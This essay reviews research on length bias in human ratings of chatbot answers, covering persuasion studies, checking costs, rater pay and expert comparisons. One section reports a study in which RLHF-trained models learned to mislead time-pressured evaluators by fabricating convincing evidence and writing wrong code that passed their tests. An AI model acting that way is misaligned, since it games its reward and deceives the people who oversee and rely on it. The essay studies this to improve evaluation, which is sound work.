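In a 2026 study, Tan, Yin and Nov of New York University tested how a chatbot's response time affects what people think of its answers. They presented it at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and the university's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2026), describes the experiment. The 240 participants asked a chatbot for advice or for help with creative tasks, such as drafting text. The researchers randomly assigned them to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a response and kept the responses the same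 in all three conditions. Those who waited two seconds were more likely to see the response as less thoughtful, and participants rated slower responses as more useful and intelligent. Tan's explanation is that people attribute human qualities to language models and take the pause for deliberation, or in her words "the AI going deeper into what I asked".

If Tan is right, people read something like effort into a chatbot's behaviour and give it credit for the answer. The experiment varied delay, not length, but delay may account for part of the length preference in live chat, where Scale AI's users also favoured answers that were slower to load. Delay can't explain a preference for length among raters who see two finished answers side by side, as the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did.

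Raters of chatbot answers may infer effort from length, but none of these studies shows that they do. The idea fits the findings that supposed effort sometimes raises ratings, that bulk raises people's estimates of their own work, and that a pause makes a chatbot seem more thoughtful. Each study leaves out a step between length and a higher rating. Kruger and colleagues told people directly how much effort the work took and left the work unchanged, so nobody had to infer effort from size. Josephs and colleagues varied size but never asked about quality.

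A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether raters prefer longer answers partly because they seem to take more effort. Researchers would show raters expansion pairs, in which one answer is a longer version of the other, and ask how much work went into each. They would tell half the raters that a model had produced both versions in under a second. Effort would be a real part of the explanation if estimates of it rose with length and the preference for the longer version shrank among raters told about the speed. If those raters kept their preference while agreeing that neither version took any work, effort would not help explain it.

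### Thoroughness

Longer answers often cover more, as the previous section showed, so raters can expect more coverage from a longer answer without assuming that it took more effort. This does not explain why people would credit a longer answer with more coverage when its content is the same as a shorter one's.

Goldberg and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on how people judge academic peer reviews. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites this work and reports that readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information in them was the same. Calling a review informative is a judgement about coverage, so this is good evidence that people infer thoroughness from length, though the readers were judging human writing. They may have read everything and then given extra credit for length, like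 the rater in the earlier table, or they may have skimmed and guessed at what they had skipped.

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020) analysed a large set of school essays scored by highly trained raters, and found that length affected the scores even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Researchers disagree about whether that is a bias. A student who can fill two pages on a topic in the time allowed has shown some writing ability, and a teacher may be right to give credit for it. But length is no evidence of a chatbot's ability, because any current model can fill two pages on any topic.

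Length may also affect several judgements at once. In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) studied rough ideas from the early stage of product development. People rated ideas higher when they were expressed in more words, and the effect was especially strong for creativity. Kornish and Jones explain the stronger effect by saying that creativity combines novelty and usefulness, and that length is a cue to both, so its effects add up.

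If a creativity score were novelty multiplied by usefulness, and extra words raised each by 5 per cent, the score would rise by 10.25 per cent (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025). A rater comparing two chatbot answers also has to combine qualities such as completeness, accuracy and clarity. A small effect of length on each could therefore produce a larger effect on the overall choice, although Kornish and Jones did not test this with chatbots.

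Their result can't be attributed to thoroughness alone. A longer description may make an idea look more fully worked out, or it may suggest that someone spent more time on it. Correctness is an unlikely explanation, because a rough product idea isn't right or wrong the way an answer about the seasons is.

### Correctness and persuasion

Persuasion researchers have long studied whether length makes people believe a claim. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule of thumb they call "length implies strength". People who follow it agree more with long messages than with short ones. Argument quality should have little influence on these readers, because judging it requires careful attention to the content. Wood and colleagues studied how use of the rule depends on what readers already know about the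 subject.

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from Petty and Cacioppo (1984). A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), describes the procedure. Participants read a message in favour of introducing a graduation exam. To vary how much they cared, the researchers told some that the exam would start the following year and others that it would start in ten years. The message contained three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Petty and Cacioppo had picked the arguments in a preliminary test and made sure the weak ones were no harder to understand than the strong ones. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

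When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected people's opinions but their quality did not. These readers seem to have gone by the number without evaluating the arguments. When the exam was a year away, quality mattered and number had no overall effect, because nine strong arguments persuaded people more than three did, while nine weak ones persuaded them less. Readers with something at stake seem to have evaluated what they read, so each extra weak argument gave them another reason to doubt the proposal.

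*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) had earlier found nearly the opposite. Chaiken gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. She raised the stakes for some participants by leading them to expect a discussion of the same topic at a later session. Those participants changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likeability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss a different topic changed their opinions more when the communicator was likeable, and the number of arguments had no effect.

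Both experiments compared a message with one that contained three times as many arguments, so the size of the contrast doesn't explain why their results disagree. Chaiken's less involved readers may have used an easier cue, whether they liked the communicator, and so had no need to count arguments. Voters on Chatbot Arena can't rely on reputation because the models are unnamed, so they have fewer cues besides length, though formatting and tone remain. This is speculation, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

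A crowdworker who rates answers to a stranger's question has less at stake than the user who typed it, and is probably more like the students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment whose exam was ten years off. Scale AI's users rated answers to their own questions and still favoured long ones. This is consistent with the experiment, where involved readers also preferred more arguments as long as the arguments were strong, because many long chatbot answers presumably contain more good points.

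These experiments support the idea that people infer correctness from quantity, in the sense that participants agreed more with a proposal after reading more reasons for it. They provide little evidence about padding, because nine arguments contain more content than three, even when all of them are weak, and neither experiment compared a short argument with a wordier version of itself. Participants were also judging a policy, on which informed people may differ, while a chatbot's answer is often just true or false.

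### How explanation length affects belief in chatbot answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested answers that were definitely right or wrong, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). The models they used, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and Google's PaLM 2, are now old, but the findings about the human participants are less dated.

Two of the three experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from school subjects to professional exams. The third used trivia questions. The researchers had a model answer each question and then write several explanations for its answer. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with one explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific and paid about $12 an hour. Most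 of them had no expertise in the subjects. For the trivia questions, the researchers told them not to look anything up.

The explanations came in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The prompt set no length limit for the long version and specified as few words as possible for the short one. The third and shortest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median length of 9 words. The table gives the median lengths of the other two.

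| Model and type of question | Participants | Long explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 60 | 115 words | 34 words |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60 | 64 words | 24 words |
| GPT-4o-mini, short answer | 59 | 95 words | 24 words |

All nine explanations of a question defended the same answer, and across participants every question appeared about equally often in each style. Long explanations therefore defended correct answers almost exactly as often as short ones did. A rater who trusted an answer more because its explanation was long was, on average, making a mistake.

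Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for the three experiments combined, which means the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Someone who had thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a difference at 25/26, or about 96 per cent. By the convention the researchers use, a Bayes factor above 10 is strong evidence that a difference exists, but it does not measure how large the difference is.

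The Bayes factor for short explanations over bare statements was even higher, at more than 100. But only the short explanations gave a reason, so the comparison between long and short explanations is a better test of whether more words add to belief once people have a reason.

Greater trust would still be useful if it went mainly to the right answers. To check this, the researchers calculated the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a participant gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one:

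$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{pos}} \times N_{\text{neg}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{pos}}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{neg}}} I(C_i > C_j)$$

$N_{\text{pos}}$ and $N_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. $C_i$ is the participant's confidence in correct answer $i$, and $C_j$ is their confidence in incorrect answer $j$. The function $I$ equals 1 if the correct answer got the higher confidence rating and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

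For example, a participant might give three correct answers confidence ratings of 90, 70 and 60 per cent and two incorrect answers ratings of 80 and 50. The correct answer has the higher rating in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. If longer explanations raise all five ratings by 10 points, the participant becomes more confident, but the order of the ratings is the same and the AUC is still 0.67.

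Similarly, about 100 extra words of explanation in the experiments made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, which means the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. Steyvers and colleagues class that as moderate evidence for no difference.

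This second result is less secure than the first. The researchers assigned the phrases "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to whether the answer was right, and the phrases strongly affected the ratings. Random statements of confidence would push every AUC towards 0.5 and could hide a small benefit from the longer explanations. Each participant also saw only about 13 questions at each length, so the individual scores must have been noisy. An earlier experiment by the same team, with the models' ordinary explanations and no added statements of confidence, gave AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60, which is higher but still close to guessing. The models' internal probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' accuracy that the explanations didn't convey.

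Some of the extra words were informative. One question asked what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The right answer is velocity. The long, confident explanation was that the carts have different masses and therefore different kinetic energies and momenta, which rules out all the other options. The short, confident explanation for the same answer was that collisions conserve velocity, when in fact they conserve momentum. Readers who know some physics have good reason to prefer the long explanation, but other readers can tell only that both explanations give a reason and that the long one is more detailed.

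Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and used simple cues such as length to predict accuracy. Their data also fit a more thoughtful account. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might reason that a wrong answer is hard to defend at length, so a long defence is a good sign. That is often true of people but probably much less true of language models. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces whatever text makes that answer look likely, so it can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

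Either way, the study supports the idea that people infer correctness from length, and it is the only one of these studies to do so with text from chatbots. It doesn't show that participants thought the model had worked hard, because the researchers didn't ask them. Participants may have trusted longer explanations more because they seemed more thorough, but the experiment can't separate that from a direct effect of length on belief.

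The participants also never chose between two answers, so the study measured belief in an answer rather than preference for it. When both answers in a pair reach the same conclusion, believing it gives a rater no reason to prefer either, so any preference for the longer one must come from something else, such as a wish for more detail. Belief matters more when the answers disagree and the rater can't tell which is right. If a longer explanation makes its conclusion more credible there too, raters will sometimes choose a wrong answer over a shorter, correct one, and a reward model will learn from that choice.

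## How checking costs and time pressure add to the weight of length

A rater can see which of two answers is longer before reading either. Finding out which is more accurate takes time, effort and often knowledge that the rater lacks, which are the checking costs. The less a rater checks, the more the verdict depends on first impressions, which include length. For example, participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had little basis for questioning a long and confident explanation.

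### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $d$ be how much better the longer answer is. Before reading, the rater guesses from experience that $d$ is about 0.5, with a variance of 1. In this pair, $d$ is actually $-0.5$, so the longer answer is worse. Checking for $t$ minutes gives the rater a signal $s$, a noisy reading of $d$ with variance $4/t$, so doubling the time halves the variance.

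A sensible rater weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The first impression gets a weight of 1 and the signal a weight of $t/4$:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{0.5 + \frac{t}{4}\,s}{1 + \frac{t}{4}}$$

If the signal happens to equal the truth, $s = -0.5$, this becomes

$$\hat{d} = \frac{0.5 - 0.125\,t}{1 + 0.25\,t}$$

The table shows this estimate for several checking times. It also shows how often the rater would choose the longer answer, given the noise in the signal, for this pair and for a pair of equally good answers.

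| Minutes of checking | Estimate when the longer answer is worse by 0.5 | Chance of choosing it | Chance of choosing the longer answer when both are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | +0.30 | 77% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 8 | −0.17 | 36% | 64% |
| 16 | −0.30 | 23% | 60% |

After one minute the rater still thinks the worse answer is better. The evidence takes four minutes to cancel the first impression, and the rater favors the better answer only after that. A vote also doesn't show how weak the preference was, since a rater with an estimate of +0.02 votes for the same answer as one with +0.30.

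The last column shows length bias in the strict sense, because the longer answer is no better. Checking reduces the influence of the first impression but on average reveals no evidence against the longer answer, so the bias shrinks slowly and remains after 16 minutes.

Like the earlier estimate of unread content, this rule is sensible if the 0.5 is right on average, but it becomes misleading once chatbots have learned to pad their answers.

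### Longer answers take longer to check

In the example, a minute of checking was equally informative whatever the length of the answers. More realistically, a pair with twice as many words takes twice as long to check to the same standard. For a pair $w$ times as long, the variance of the signal is then $4w/t$, and it takes $4w$ minutes of checking, instead of 4, to cancel the first impression. A rater with four minutes who would have been undecided about the original pair now has an estimate of +0.17 if the pair is twice as long and +0.30 if it is four times as long. The chance of choosing the worse answer rises from 50 per cent for the original pair to 64 per cent and 77 per cent for the longer ones. Padding can therefore help a bad answer even if it doesn't improve the first impression, because it uses up time in which the rater might have found the mistake.

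Checking a real answer can take a long time. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), experts with formal education in their field and at least three years of work experience checked chatbot answers to questions they had written themselves. The answers were fairly short, about 152 tokens, but contained 5.79 claims on average, counting each sentence as a claim. In *U-Lens* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people decide what to verify in long answers, users took an average of 3.52 minutes per check without the tool and 2.65 minutes with it. At the slower rate, checking every claim in a typical ExpertQA answer would take about 20 minutes, and comparing two answers would take about 40. These estimates are probably too high, because *U-Lens* users had a limited number of checks and may have saved them for difficult statements.

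The experts in the study by Malaviya and colleagues called only slightly more than half of the claims definitely correct. They were assessing answers in their own field, yet the researchers suggest that it may be hard to judge factual accuracy with much confidence in a short time. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the claims were less than very relevant, and some just restated the question. The answers came from 2023 systems, but any padded text gives raters the same problem, because they have to read a sentence to learn that it doesn't need checking.

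Many raters don't read all of a long answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The 300 annotators, recruited on Prolific, rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. The effect was stronger in the answers they rejected. Annotators who stop halfway, like the skimming rater described earlier, can judge the rest only by its length.

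### Errors that crowdworkers miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much crowdworkers overlook. They used 2023 language models to generate product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained errors such as false statements, repetition or irrelevant material. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

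Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. False statements and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less, although they arguably do more harm. This fits the explanation that the features quickest to check affect scores most, since a refusal is obvious at a glance but a false statement may take several minutes to find.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write more or less assertively, or in more or less complex language. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

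| Requested style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

For ordinary answers, the crowdworkers' figure is about a fifth of the researchers'. Some of that gap may come from how the study combined annotations. In the first experiment, the researchers took the most common verdict of four annotators, and the later experiment had a similar setup. If each annotator has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error and a tie counts as half, the combined rate is about 10 per cent, so majority voting tends to discard reports of errors that take work to find.

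Assertive answers widened the gap, because the researchers found slightly more false statements in them and the crowdworkers found fewer. With only about 60 checked answers per style, the researchers' increase from 20.3 to 24.6 per cent amounts to two or three answers, so it is safer to conclude that assertive answers were no more accurate than ordinary ones, even though crowdworkers trusted them more. Complex language did not noticeably change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, but it did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2 per cent of the complex answers and the crowdworkers in 3.2 per cent. Repetition is a form of padding that attentive readers can spot without outside knowledge.

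Overall quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68 and with perceived complexity at 0.53, though an answer may also seem more assertive because it is good.

Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone of answers, but not their length or the time available. They did plot quality against length, and found that annotators preferred longer answers up to the point where repetition became a problem. The hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer factual claims that could be wrong. The researchers found the fewest errors in these answers, but the crowdworkers reported the most. This could be because raters trust longer answers, or because they distrust a hesitant tone.

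First impressions may also affect checking. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. These mismatched answers should have scored low on relevance, but they should have been about as factually accurate as the others. Annotators still reported more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall opinion early and that it influences how they judge each type of error.

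The worked example assumed, too optimistically, that checking gives an unbiased reading of the truth. If a rater who likes the look of the longer answer reads it charitably, the signal might centre on −0.25 instead of −0.5. Cancelling the first impression would then take eight minutes instead of four.

### Wrong answers under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model. The researchers had people evaluate outputs from small models before and after this training.

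In the reading task, evaluators saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, so they could read perhaps a fifth of it. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

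The training made people approve the outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, while the outputs became barely more correct. The table shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged to be right.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
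| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were making an effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, up from 540 before training). The reading questions could also be answered, since the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Three minutes was probably too short for many of the questions, but Wen and colleagues had no untimed group, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error rate was due to the time limit.

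Haste may not explain everything, because a model can apparently learn to mislead hurried people from feedback given without time pressure. The judgements behind the second row of the table came from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training on them raised the false positive rate about as much as training on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users may spend only a minute on a comparison.

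When the researchers trained a model to be correct rather than just to win approval, the false positive rate rose much less, which supports their view that the models had exploited flaws in human judgement. A preference for length may have been one of those flaws, but their analysis covers other features of the answers. In the reading task, the model trained to win approval invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently and made subtler errors of reasoning. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. The study shows that limited checking lets bad answers through and that training can make this worse, but it doesn't show that longer answers benefit.

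### What raters earn by checking

How much annotators check also depends on whether the pay makes it worthwhile. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate the quality of a pair of answers and £0.60 to mark the errors in a pair. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than 1.4 minutes to rate and less than 2.8 minutes to check for errors. In that time, the error-checkers had to read a prompt and two answers, look for seven kinds of error in each answer, and use Google or Wikipedia to verify the facts.

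These rates reward speed. A crowdworker who spent four minutes on each quality rating, the break-even point in the worked example, would earn £4.50 an hour, while one who spent eight minutes would earn £2.25.

| Task | Pay | Time per item | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, quality | £0.30 a pair | Under 1.4 minutes, implied by median pay | No request to check facts |
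| Hosking and colleagues, errors | £0.60 a pair | Under 2.8 minutes, implied by median pay | Google and Wikipedia |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | Limit of 3 minutes | The passage |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | $1 to $9, depending on accuracy and confidence | Limit of 10 minutes | Test runs, with copying disabled |

Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the programming task to stop evaluators from pasting the code into ChatGPT. This keeps the data from recording what might be a chatbot's opinion instead of a person's, but it also removes one of the easier ways to check the code. A rule against looking things up would have a larger effect, because extra time barely helps someone who doesn't know the subject and can't consult a source.

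Bonuses for correct verdicts give raters a reason to check, and they may be why Wen and colleagues' evaluators used all their time. In the programming task, though, the payments also rewarded guessing. An evaluator earned $2 for answering "unsure", $9 for being right with full confidence and $1 for being wrong with full confidence, so someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. The researchers deliberately discouraged unsure answers, but a rater who has to commit without knowing will fall back on whatever impression they have.

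Raters can also hurry without pressure from pay or a deadline. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues typically took about two minutes per evaluation, although they could spend up to 20 and some were volunteering through their firms' pro bono programmes. A longer time limit may not make raters check more if they already feel sure.

### When raters check one another

Employers of raters often can't tell which verdicts are right, so a natural quality check is to compare raters with one another. Someone who often disagrees with the majority looks careless and may lose the work. This method is reasonable if raters' mistakes are independent, because careless raters will then disagree with everyone, including each other, but it works badly if raters all make the same mistake.

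Suppose that the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and that most raters hurry and always pick it. They agree with one another on every pair and are right in 70. A careful rater who is right 90 per cent of the time picks the longer answer in 66 pairs, 63 where it is better and 3 where it is worse, and so agrees with the majority 66 per cent of the time. A platform that removed everyone who agreed with the majority less than 70 per cent of the time would remove the careful rater and keep the hurried ones. Raters who understood the rule would also learn to guess what others will choose, and length is easy to coordinate on because everyone can see it.

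If most raters were careful, the same rule would catch the hurried ones instead. The outcome depends on which kind of rater is more common, and low pay per item makes hurried raters more likely.

People agree more about what is easy to see. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Selecting raters or pairs for high agreement would favour judgements like spotting refusals. In their review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues also warn that raters can agree because they rely on the same surface features.

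de Langis and colleagues compared annotators who agreed with annotators who didn't. Both groups read almost the same share of the words, 58 and 57 per cent, so an agreement filter would not have removed the people who skimmed. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. Slow reading may be a sign of a difficult pair, so this doesn't show that agreement filters punish care. There is also some evidence on the other side, because annotators who agreed were more likely to have gone back to reread part of the text. The researchers take the equal reading shares as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of annotations. That follows only if agreement is a good measure of quality, and raters who share a preference for length would agree without being right.

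Attention checks have a similar weakness. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, annotators rated the off-topic answers lower than the answers beside them more than 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But it takes only a few seconds to notice that an answer is off-topic, so passing such a test is weak evidence that somebody would look up a date. Wen and colleagues used a stricter check. They gave evaluators ten practice items with known answers, monitored their accuracy, and kept 35 of 45 people for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming. A check for length bias should also include some pairs in which the longer answer is known to contain an error.

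### Why haste might favour short answers

One objection is that a rater in a hurry should prefer short answers because they are quicker to read. Long answers are tiring, and a rater who wants to move on may resent them.

Time pressure can favor the shorter answer, but less directly than it seems. Choosing the shorter answer doesn't save the rater any time, since both answers are on the screen and the vote comes after the reading. If the text is too long, the rater can skip the rest and vote. Time pressure favors the shorter answer only if the rater counts the extra reading against the longer one or imagines being a user who wants a quick reply.

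The earlier estimate of unread content can include this. It credited an answer with $r$ relevant points for each of its $L - n$ unread words. If the rater also subtracts $c$ points per word for the nuisance, the unread part changes the rating by

$$(r - c)(L - n)$$

Suppose a rater leaves 300 words unread and $r$ is half a point per 100 words. If the rater mildly dislikes long text, with $c$ at 0.2 points per 100 words, the longer answer ends up 0.9 points ahead. If the dislike is strong, with $c$ at 0.7, the longer answer ends up 0.6 points behind. Either gap grows as the rater leaves more text unread, so time pressure can help or hurt the longer answer, depending on whether the rater expects the unread text to be worth reading.

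Time pressure should favor the long answer when the question seems to call for detail, raters can skip text freely, and nobody will find out whether they were right. It should favor the short answer when the question needs only a line, raters have to get through all the text before voting, or they have to defend their verdict. Someone who must justify a choice in two minutes may prefer the only answer they can finish checking. A person who has to use the answer straight away, say to fix a computer during a meeting, is likely to have a much higher $c$ than a paid rater.

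The evidence is mixed. Annotators in the mouse-tracking study skipped more of the answer they rejected, so they did not usually choose the answer they had read less of. But de Langis and colleagues think the annotators often stopped reading an answer because they had recognised early that it was weaker. In the study of spoken answers, having to hear every word did not turn listeners against longer answers.

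Yang and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison. Lawyers chose the higher-level document in 64.9 per cent of the faster half of evaluations and 70.8 per cent of the slower half. The higher-level document was nearly always the longer one, so the slower evaluations favoured length more. Taken alone, this supports the objection. However, the longer documents were meant to be better, and in the worked example, too, extra time would raise the estimate if the longer answer were better by more than its length suggested. The lawyers also chose their own pace, and may have slowed down for tasks that interested them or that they knew well. Even in the faster half, they chose the longer document in nearly two-thirds of comparisons, so haste did not make them prefer short documents.

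### How to test the effect of time

The evidence that time pressure strengthens the preference for longer answers is indirect. It includes studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as well as Petty and Cacioppo's experiment on readers with little at stake. None of these studies randomly varied how much time raters had and measured how often they chose the longer answer.

Yang and colleagues had lawyers alternate between two ways of judging documents. For some tasks the lawyers compared documents directly. For others they scored each document against a list of criteria, which took a median of 4.7 minutes. The higher-level document, nearly always the longer one, won 66.9 per cent of the direct comparisons but only 54.2 per cent of the comparisons based on scores. Going through the criteria may have led the lawyers to give length less weight, or the criteria may have missed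 real strengths of the better documents. Because the method changed along with the time, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores were more closely related to errors among people who had marked the errors first than among people who only rated quality. Checking seems to have made errors count for more, but some of the difference probably reflects a wish to be consistent, because the same people marked the errors and gave the overall scores. The researchers did not report whether the people who checked for errors also cared less about length.

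A proper experiment would need three kinds of pair:

- expansion pairs, in which the longer answer adds no content
- pairs in which the longer answer contains a planted error
- pairs in which the longer answer adds something useful and correct

Researchers would randomly assign raters one, four or eight minutes and lock the voting button until the time was up, since a limit alone doesn't stop people from finishing early. They would let half the raters use a search engine, and would pay half a flat rate and the other half a bonus for correct verdicts. Raters would also mark any errors they found, so the researchers could tell who missed an error and who saw it but still preferred the longer answer.

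If checking makes raters rely less on length, they should choose the longer answer less often as they get more time, and the drop should be fastest in pairs with a planted error. They should still choose it often when the extra content is useful. If time pressure makes raters prefer short answers, the one-minute group should choose the longer answer least often. If extra time helps only the raters who can search, raters mainly lack knowledge rather than time, and paying them to work more slowly would achieve little.

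A further condition could show some raters the answers one paragraph at a time, with no sign of how much was left. These raters would read the same content without seeing its length at the start. If length matters mainly as a first impression, they should have a weaker preference for longer answers, especially in the one-minute group.

The experiment would need only about 380 independent judgements in each condition to detect a fall in length preference from 65 to 55 per cent, and more if each rater judged several pairs. As a first step, anyone could use the data that Hosking, Yang and de Langis and their colleagues have all released to test whether annotators who skipped more of the text were also more likely to choose the longer answer. But raters who choose to read quickly may differ in other ways from those who read slowly, so only random assignment could show that the lack of time was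 the cause.

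## Crowdworkers compared with experts

Experts in a subject can check an answer faster than people who have to look everything up, so they should have less need to judge it by its length. It is hard to establish whether they do rely on length less, partly because researchers use "expert" for people with very different kinds of knowledge.

### Who counts as an expert

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had experts compare two answers to a question about whether the body absorbs all blood clots. One expert marked an answer down for claiming that blood thinners break up clots, which they can't do. Catching that mistake takes medical knowledge, which annotators wouldn't get from a degree in an unrelated field or a day's training in how to rate chatbot answers, though the training might remind them to look the claim up.

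Studies use "expert" for three kinds of rater: educated readers, who have a degree in any subject; trained annotators, who have learned and practised a set of rating rules; and subject specialists, who have studied or worked in the field the question comes from. One person can be all three, but only specialist knowledge should make facts much easier to check.

### Two predictions

Raters who need less time to check an answer should show less length bias. In the worked example of the previous section, a specialist who learned four times as much from each minute of checking would need 4 minutes to reach the verdict that took the other rater 16. This is consistent with the 1985 persuasion study by Wood and colleagues, known for the finding that message length sways readers who know little about the subject.

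But specialists may favour longer answers more than crowdworkers do, because they notice what a short answer leaves out. Someone who has never studied hair loss might not notice that an explanation of baldness skips genetics. An expert in the study by Xu and colleagues pointed out that both answers had left it out, and preferred the answer that gave two causes to the one that gave a single theory.

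Both predictions can be true. Experts can check answers more easily, which should reduce their length bias, most clearly in expansion pairs. They also notice more omissions, which should make them prefer longer answers more often in ordinary pairs, where the longer answer usually covers more. An expert could therefore be indifferent to padding and still choose the longer answer in most real comparisons.

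### An experiment with twelve kinds of answer

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked crowdworkers, experts and two LLM judges to compare the same kinds of answer. They took 40 general questions from a set of 80, leaving out maths, coding, estimation, role play and creative writing, which need special skills or depend on taste. For each question, GPT-4 wrote one correct answer and five flawed ones. Of the flawed answers, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors, and one had about three major ones. The other two imitated learners of English, an advanced learner who makes spelling mistakes and an intermediate learner who makes grammatical mistakes.

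GPT-4 wrote twelve answers, one of about 100 words and one of about 50 for each of the six kinds. The researchers reviewed every answer by hand and edited any that lacked the intended errors. For a question about coping with stress, the major errors included advice to drink 10 cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Showing every pair in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowdworkers were 377 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99 per cent. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, less than half the time it takes to read two 100-word answers.

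The 20 experts judged only 200 of the comparisons, ten each, and spent about two minutes on each. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Because the questions needed no special knowledge, the experiment can't show how specialists would behave. The LLM judges were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1, both long out of date.

Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each kind of answer starts with 1,000 points and gains points when it does better than expected. The expected score of answer A against answer B is

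$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. With equal ratings the expected score is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 100 points it is 64 per cent. The table shows how many points the long version of each kind of answer was ahead of the short one.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
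| Correct | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 72 | 173 | 427 | 268 |
| About three minor factual errors | 80 | 151 | 355 | 291 |
| About three major factual errors | 88 | 60 | 151 | 197 |
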